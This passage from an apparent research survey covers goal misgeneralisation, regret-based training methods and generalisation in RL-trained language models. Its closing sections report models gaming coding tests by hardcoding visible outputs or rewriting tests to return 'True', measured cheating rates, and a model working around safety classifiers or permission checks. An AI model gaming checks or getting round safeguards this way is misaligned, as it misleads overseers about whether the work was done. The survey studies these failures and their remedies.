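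The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not that it will. More precise training can rule it out. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return, its average regret on the distinguishing training levels is at most $\varepsilon / \alpha$, so training has to be more precise when these levels are rarer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a policy within 0.01 of the best may fail on all of them, but one within 0.001 has an average regret of at most 0.1 on them.

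In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) report experiments that suggest why imprecise training might end with the proxy. They trained an agent by ordinary methods in a small grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could, and only later went directly to the cheese. At each change, average regret fell and a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Stopping training at the middle stage would have left an agent that heads for the corner, even though most episodes distinguished the two goals.

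The second theorem concerns regret. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any distribution of levels $\Lambda_{\text{use}}$ that the adversary could have chosen. The proof is one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \Lambda_{\text{use}}}\left[\rho(\pi, i)\right] \;\le\; \max_i \rho(\pi, i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'} \max_i \rho(\pi', i) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

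The last step holds because an agent that sees the level can follow the best policy for each level, so it has zero regret on every level. The left-hand side then equals how far the policy's return falls short of the best return.

The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so designers don't have to know what it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution must have a largest regret of at most $\varepsilon$. If the adversary only finds levels within $\eta$ of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

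However, the same $\varepsilon$ is much stricter in the second theorem. A maximum regret of 0.01 requires nearly perfect play even on the rarest level, and neither theorem shows that a learning algorithm will achieve it.

### Replaying and editing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods. Domain randomisation draws a fresh batch of levels from a fixed distribution each round, so it trains the policy for the highest average return.

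The other two methods approximate an adversary by keeping a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. The first, a version of prioritised level replay, generates new levels in some rounds and estimates the agent's regret on them without training. In other rounds, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. The second, ACCEL, does the same but also makes 12 small random edits to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. If the agent's estimated regret on the edited level is high, ACCEL stores that level too.

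Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. One estimator subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. The other calculates the best return exactly, by finding the shortest path to the cheese or, in a more complicated game, by comparing 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect objects. An exact calculation is feasible only in small worlds, so results that use it show what these methods could do with a better estimator than designers usually have.

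### Results in three grid worlds

The experiments used three worlds of 13 by 13 squares, based on earlier ones by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. In one, Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake does almost as well as one that wants only chests. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the mouse that values keys wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

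| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

With smaller shares, agents trained by domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones.

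The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, they all worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with the exact best return was robust in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In most cases, distinguishing levels made up a much larger share of the stored levels than of the generated ones, as the theory predicts.

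Keys and Chests was the exception, because ACCEL did worse there than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best return from past attempts. With only three chests in a level, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best attempt so far can be far below what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low on the levels where the agent most needs practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that these biased estimates did more harm because ACCEL was free to edit levels.

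Regret-based training also took about twice as long in the two cheese worlds, 80 minutes per run instead of 40, because the program has to play extra levels to assess them. Training for longer with domain randomisation did not fully remove the difference in robustness. In Cheese on a Dish, with a share of 0.1 per cent, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

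These thresholds depend on details of the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares.

### Levels the adversary cannot reach

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If none of these distinguishes the goals, an agent that pursues the proxy has no regret on any of them. In the moved-coin experiment, an adversary restricted to levels with the coin at the far right could not have prevented the failure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a similar result for any training method, when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training setting.

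Replay can only select from levels the generator produces. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even if the generator always put the cheese in the corner. The designers still had to let the cheese's position change.

The adversary may not need every kind of distinguishing level. In another experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing training levels was always within a limited area around the corner, but in the tests it could be anywhere. The regret-based methods succeeded in some cases, while domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the area. However, maps of individual agents' performance showed blind spots, cheese positions that an agent handled badly although it coped with most others.

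### If the reward is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. They acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and regret-based training could then do harm. Suppose the reward program wrongly counts a yellow sponge as cheese, and one maze in 10,000 contains a sponge. Under domain randomisation, the error hardly affects training. A mouse that goes to the real cheese has high measured regret in the sponge mazes, so a regret-maximising adversary would keep choosing those mazes, and the mouse would learn to go to sponges.

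*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies agents whose training reward only approximates the true objective. Such agents can earn high rewards through unintended behaviour. Minimising regret does not protect against this, because the regret is calculated from the same faulty reward.

### Estimating the best possible return

Computing exact regret requires the best policy for every level, and designers who had those policies would have little need to train an agent. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task. On 2,500 levels chosen to cover the whole range of success rates, an estimate based on the best return so far correlated slightly with how often the agent succeeded, but not with how much the agent could still learn from a level.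 The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. Training on exact regret worked well in worlds simple enough to compute it, so the problem was with the estimates.

Rutherford and colleagues' finding may not apply fully to the estimator in the cheese experiments. They blame the critic, whose predictions were poor because the robot could see little of its surroundings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the returns the agent actually obtained instead of a critic's predictions.

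Rutherford and colleagues suggest choosing levels by "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. Agents trained this way outperformed those trained with replay, ACCEL and domain randomisation in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same measure for a more complex game world.

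A weakness of learnability for goal misgeneralisation is that it is low when the agent almost always fails. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner of a maze and finds the cheese by chance in 2 per cent of its attempts. Its regret is 0.98, but the learnability is only 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. If the mouse never finds the cheese, the learnability is zero.

An estimate based on the best return so far is also zero until the mouse first succeeds, then jumps to about 0.98. At a success rate of 2 per cent, the mouse needs 35 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the method may discard the maze before then.

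*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes a regret estimate that gives a high score to levels where the agent does worse than its critic predicted at some point in the episode. In mazes that sometimes require a key to open a door, replay did very badly with the older estimates and much better with this one, while choosing levels by learnability also did badly. These experiments tested whether agents could solve mazes, not which goal they pursued. The new estimate might also help prevent goal misgeneralisation, since a critic that predicts a reward in the corner will be wrong when the corner is empty. But it gives a zero score to any level the agent has never solved, so it could still miss the levels where a proxy goal does the most damage.

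Another option is to compare the agent with other agents. If any policy does better than the agent on a level, the difference is a lower bound on the agent's regret, even if that policy is far from optimal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search for situations in which TiZero, a strong football-playing program, does worse than a reference policy. A nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero in about 90 per cent of the situations the search found, including one in which TiZero shot into its own goal.

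### When the agent cannot see the level

So far, the agent has known which level it is in. If it doesn't, some regret may be unavoidable. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to this case. A policy's average regret now has two parts, its shortfall from the best available policy and the unavoidable regret. The guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where

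$$g = \min_\pi \max_i \rho(\pi, i) \;-\; \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \Lambda_{\text{use}}}\left[\rho(\pi, i)\right].$$

This is the difference between the lowest possible worst-case regret and the lowest possible average regret in use.

In the house with two doors, looking first always has a regret of 0.1, and no policy has a lower worst case. If the reward is equally likely to be behind either door, 0.1 is also the lowest average regret, so $g = 0$ and looking is best. If the reward is on the left 95 per cent of the time, opening the left door has an average regret of 0.05, so $g = 0.05$. The minimax regret policy is still to look first, which earns 0.9, while opening the left door earns 0.95. This difference of 0.05 is the largest loss that the guarantee allows.

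A policy that guesses from memorised wallpaper can have a regret of 1, because an adversary can build a house with familiar wallpaper and put the reward behind the other door. Minimax regret therefore favours looking over memorising, but only if the adversary can build new houses. If it can only replay the training houses, and each has its own wallpaper, guessing from memory has no regret and looking has a regret of 0.1. On a fixed set of instances, minimising regret can favour memorisation just as maximising average return does.

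Regret can also be misleading if the benchmark uses information the agent cannot have. Suppose the agent gets a single pull on the gambling machine where lever A pays with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow chance events within a level, so always pulling A has zero regret by their definition. But if each frozen outcome counts as a separate level, the adversary can choose one in which only B pays, where pulling A has a regret of 1. Tossing a coin between the levers then gives the lowest worst-case regret, but it earns 0.5 on average instead of the 0.6 from always pulling A.

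### Regret that stalls training

Unavoidable regret can also keep an agent from practising where it could improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two kinds of maze. In a T-maze, the agent cannot tell which arm leads to the goal. It gets 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, with a regret of 1. In an ordinary maze, it can see its way to the goal, which is worth at most 0.9, so its regret never exceeds 0.9 however badly it plays. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes.

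An agent that guesses in T-mazes and heads for the corner in ordinary mazes therefore satisfies minimax regret, even if it never finds the goal in the ordinary ones. If people use the agent only in ordinary mazes, $g$ is 1, and the guarantee allows it to fail completely.

Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with exact regret. With replay, the agent trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly in ordinary mazes. In another game, the agent had to find the correct lever among 64. The adversary could either show the agent the answer or hide it and multiply the rewards by ten. With replay, the answer was almost always hidden, and the trained agent failed to pull the correct lever even when it could see which one it was.

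Their remedy, ReMiDi, also starts by finding a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the adversary's chosen levels, removes those levels, and minimises the largest regret on the rest, repeating as often as necessary. The overall worst case gets no worse, and the agent can keep improving elsewhere. In the lever game, ReMiDi did as well as replay when the answer was hidden and pulled the correct lever every time when it was visible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of this kind to address the gap in their own guarantee.

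ReMiDi requires knowing which situations each level can produce, which is difficult outside small worlds. Beukman and colleagues also designed their games to have high unavoidable regret. They note that such regret has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on all the levels and partly because the regret estimates were inaccurate. They expect the problem to grow as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

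### Regret does not measure harm

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparing an agent's result with the best possible one cannot separate helpful agents from harmful ones. Suppose a situation is worth 0 without the agent. An agent that earns 9 where 10 was possible has the same regret, 1, as an agent that earns −1 where 0 was possible, but the first has done a lot of good and the second has done harm.

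They propose two other reference points. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft world of random blocks where a player had been building a city. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

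In the small-grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

A small enough regret limits harm. If the agent could have left everything as it would have been without the agent, the best return is at least the baseline value, so an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best is at most $\varepsilon$ below the baseline. If the agent cannot see which level it is in, this maximum shortfall grows to $\varepsilon + g$, which may be large enough to allow a catastrophe.

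## Does the problem arise in language models trained on finite sets of tasks?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For a maths problem, the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it runs the code on a set of tests.

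A prompt together with its checker is an instance. A policy is instance-specific if it repeats a remembered answer to one prompt or uses a trick that satisfies one checker. The generalising policy uses a sound method to solve such problems.

### Where the comparison is loose

A maths prompt contains everything the model needs to work out the answer, so working it out can earn as much reward in training as remembering it. Remembering earns more if the model's method sometimes fails. Suppose the method solves 80 per cent of problems, and the model has memorised the answers to all 500 training problems. Recalling those answers earns an average reward of 1 in training instead of 0.8, but recall alone earns nothing on a new problem.

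Other prompts leave out facts, such as which file contains a fault. A model that repeatedly repairs the same faulty program can learn this fact and then skip the search that it would need in any other program.

Prompts usually differ from each other, so a language model can easily distinguish them. But pretraining changes what the model is likely to learn. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, whereas a pretrained model may already be able to solve an equation in several ways, and a few rewards can make it use those methods more often. Pretraining therefore acts as a strong prior in the sense of the epistemic POMDP. The pretraining data may also contain the answers to the test questions.

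### Recalling an answer or searching for one

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to revise its attempts. On a fixed set of problems, a policy that immediately outputs the correct answer to each one is optimal. Starting with a wrong answer and then correcting it cannot earn more reward, and it earns less if extra steps are penalised.

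They produced such a policy by limiting a model's responses to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and training it repeatedly on the same problems. The model learned to skip its reasoning and give only the answer. It became as accurate on the training problems as a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on test problems.

Their alternative is to act under a posterior over possible tasks, which they illustrate with a tree. The agent turns left or right twice and arrives at one of four candidate answers. Each is equally likely to be the correct one, which earns 1. An agent that always takes the same route has an expected return of 1/4. An adaptive agent that gets no reward rules out that answer, goes back and tries another. It finds the reward wherever it is, so its expected return is

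$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 = 1.$$

With $T$ turns on each route there are $2^T$ candidates, and the fixed route earns $2^{-T}$ on average.

Zhang and colleagues state this result for every memoryless policy, but their proof assumes that such a policy reaches only one candidate. Their formal version lets the agent return to the start, so a memoryless agent that turns at random would find the reward within four attempts with probability $1 - (3/4)^4 \approx 0.68$. For large trees, this probability is about 0.63 when the agent has as many attempts as there are candidates. Adapting therefore has an exponential advantage over a fixed route, but not over the random policy.

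The adaptive agent also needs to find out after each attempt whether its answer was right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model usually gets no such feedback when it answers a maths question. If the agent in the tree got no feedback and could submit only one answer, it would earn 1/4 however it searched. But a real model can sometimes check its own answer, for instance by substituting it into the equation.

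The BARL training method samples five solutions to each problem and treats their final answers and the correct answer as competing hypotheses. It estimates the value of each reasoning step under each hypothesis, then weights these values by the answer's probability under the model and by how well the answer fits the rewards so far. Training therefore favours changing approach once the evidence counts against the current one.

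Zhang and colleagues first tried this on a toy task with three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. The agent had 29 steps to write the prompt's token three times in a row. The prompt was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Standard reinforcement learning quickly found 000 and 111 but failed on the new prompt. BARL, which rewarded the agent for trying new triplets, did well on both the training and test prompts. It did even better when the researchers built in the knowledge that only 000, 111 and 222 could be correct. That list includes the test answer, so part of the improvement came from a well-chosen prior.

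The differences were much smaller on real maths problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on four benchmarks. GRPO is a standard algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces the better ones.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | With a reward for progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
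| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

For each method, Zhang and colleagues report the version of the model with the highest average on these same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the trained models' scores. BARL's clearer advantage was that it needed up to 50 per cent fewer tokens than GRPO. Revising more often did not in itself help, as the untrained 1.5B model revised its work more often than the BARL model but was far less accurate.

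### Training on a single problem

An agent trained on one level of a game usually learns little that helps on others, but a language model trained on one maths problem can improve on many others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same accuracy.

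Another of their training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before step 100 the model was already solving it almost every time, but its average test score rose by a further 3.4 points by step 1,540. It began to overfit after about 1,400 steps, or more than a million attempts. By step 1,860 it had learned strange behaviour specific to the sail problem, mixing correct working with gibberish in several languages, but it still solved 74 per cent of MATH500 in normal prose.

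Several control experiments suggest that the training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. The recorded answer to the sail problem is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

| What the training rewarded | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer 12.8 | 74.8 |
| The answer 12.7 | 73.4 |
| The answer 4 | 57.0 |
| The answer 929725, which the model did not learn to give | 64.4 |
| No answer; the training only encouraged varied output | 63.4 |

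More than half of the improvement therefore did not require a correct answer. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to the model learning to present its answers in the right format. Rewarding the wrong answer 4 did more harm than rewarding a wrong answer that the model never learned to give, perhaps because it reinforced bad reasoning.

The gains were smaller in a different family of models. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology.

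### When the test problems are not new

A high test score is evidence of generalisation only if the test problems are new to the model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent, although the prompt often left out part of the question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a test set published later, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent, so its pretraining data had evidently included the older problems.

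Such a model can score higher without learning any maths. Wu and colleagues confirmed that Qwen's MATH-500 score rises even when it is trained with random rewards. They trace this to a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability, here to 20 per cent in either direction. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely, including those of a memorised answer.

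They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen on 700 of them. Correct rewards steadily raised its performance above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. A model can therefore learn something new from a finite set of problems if the rewards are correct.

These findings weaken the evidence from single-problem training, since Wang and colleagues used models from the same family and some of the same benchmarks. Their AIME 2025 results offer a cleaner comparison, because Qwen could not complete any of that test's problems when given the first 60 per cent of each. Training the 7B model on the sail problem alone raised its AIME score from 6.7 to 10.8 per cent, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 14.6. The test has only 30 questions, so successive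 scores differ by about one question.

### Copying solutions or earning rewards

Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared it with reinforcement learning by changing the rules between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model used commands such as "north" in training and commands such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the new rules each time.

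| Task under the new rules | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown in images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation figures are percentages of correct steps. Reinforcement learning improved performance in every case, though only slightly in the card game, and fine-tuning always reduced it.

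Later work attributes much of this difference to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models keep applying the rules they were trained on largely because every training prompt has the same wording. When the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning, fine-tuned models matched or surpassed models trained with reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues fine-tuned their models without long worked reasoning.

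Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning also often get unequal amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem achieved less, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When fine-tuning used as many attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of sources did better, but 90 per cent of that mixture came from a model they had already trained by reinforcement learning.

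### More environments, and more varied ones

Language models can also act as agents that browse websites or operate software. For these agents, developers can add tasks within one environment or add new environments, each with its own tools and rules.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents trained in one environment and tested in others. Training usually improved their scores in the other environments too. Training on a question-answering task with a search tool raised a 7B model's score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, by 18.48 points. But training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. However, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that Sokoban, a puzzle game also set in a grid world, prepared agents well for realistic tasks. It suggests choosing training environments that contain a lot of information and require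 careful planning, but calls its evidence only indicative because the study covers few environments.

Training on more environments often helps. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models used unfamiliar tools better as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then 85, though the last ten helped less. More environments usually mean more data, so *CUA-Gym* (2026) tested the two separately. It compared 10 environments with 80 while holding the number of recorded demonstrations at 3,000, then doubled the demonstrations. More environments and more demonstrations each helped, although the models in this test learned by copying a stronger model rather than from rewards.

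Adding training environments can also reduce success. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), every environment contributed 256 training samples. Success in unseen environments peaked at 36.4 per cent with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6 per cent with 160. Success in familiar environments also fell, from 66.3 per cent with 40 training environments to 42.1 per cent with 160. Agents that had memorised the familiar environments would still have done well in them, so these agents were probably failing to learn so many different tasks at once. A better selection of environments improved the results.

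### Passing the tests without solving the task

In coding tasks, a model can also earn reward without a sound method. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and the tests use three particular lists. A program can pass by checking for those three lists and returning the expected outputs, without sorting anything. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting and lists it separately from tampering with the tests, for example by weakening them or marking them to be skipped.

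*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this behaviour with coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly, so any pass indicates cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited flaws in their tasks, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

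Newer models still cheat in tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5 per cent of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20 per cent of the time when the prompt discouraged cheating. The earlier Opus 4.6 cheated 45 and 37.5 per cent of the time, respectively. Comparable behaviour seems much rarer in everyday work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses.

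*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined how this kind of cheating starts and spreads. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They wrote the answer in one file and a second file tested it, but they could edit both. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which happened to be cheats. After further reinforcement learning, one of these models cheated on 96 per cent of problems, nearly always by making the test return "True".

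Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the models ordinary programming tasks from HumanEval, showing them up to three tests for each task and hiding the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 per cent in one model and from 4 to 41 per cent in another, and reached 17 per cent in a third. The models now cheated by copying expected outputs into their code, which was not the trick they had practised. Another language model judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

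Fine-tuning on harmless tricks can have similarly broad effects. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises an experiment in which it led to cheating in new settings and, in some cases, to unrelated harmful behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, describes an OpenAI model that learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of its coding tasks during reinforcement learning but gave no misaligned answers in the main test of broader misbehaviour.

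### Flaws that more tasks do not remove

A program that returns three memorised outputs works for only one task, but the policy that wrote it can write a similar program for any task whose prompt shows the tests. The policy therefore has a general strategy for earning reward, even though each program it writes is instance-specific. Training on more such tasks reinforces this strategy.

| Behaviour | Does it earn reward on a new task? | What makes it stop paying |
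|---|---|---|
| Recalling the answer to a training problem | No | More problems, with fewer repeats |
| Copying expected outputs from visible tests | Yes, if the new task shows its tests | Hidden tests that count towards the reward |
| Rewriting the test so that it always passes | Yes, if the model can edit the test | Tests that the model cannot edit |

The last two behaviours may leave no generalisation gap, because they exploit a flaw in the reward, and new tasks with the same kind of checker reward them just as well. Khalifa and colleagues trained on 4,000 number problems, but the same edit to the test file would also have worked on four million.

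More varied checkers could help if the trick fails on some of them, since cheating would then lose reward on those tasks. But a model that can tell which checkers the trick fools could learn to cheat only on those tasks.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on the model that cheated most. Prompts that forbade editing the tests stopped most of the cheating, but the model also solved far fewer problems, and with the stricter wording it solved none. Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning data, where they made up 1.2 per cent of examples, worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems. A penalty for tampering also worked, and its effect carried over to HumanEval, where a larger penalty cut the share of cheats from 38 to 15 per cent.
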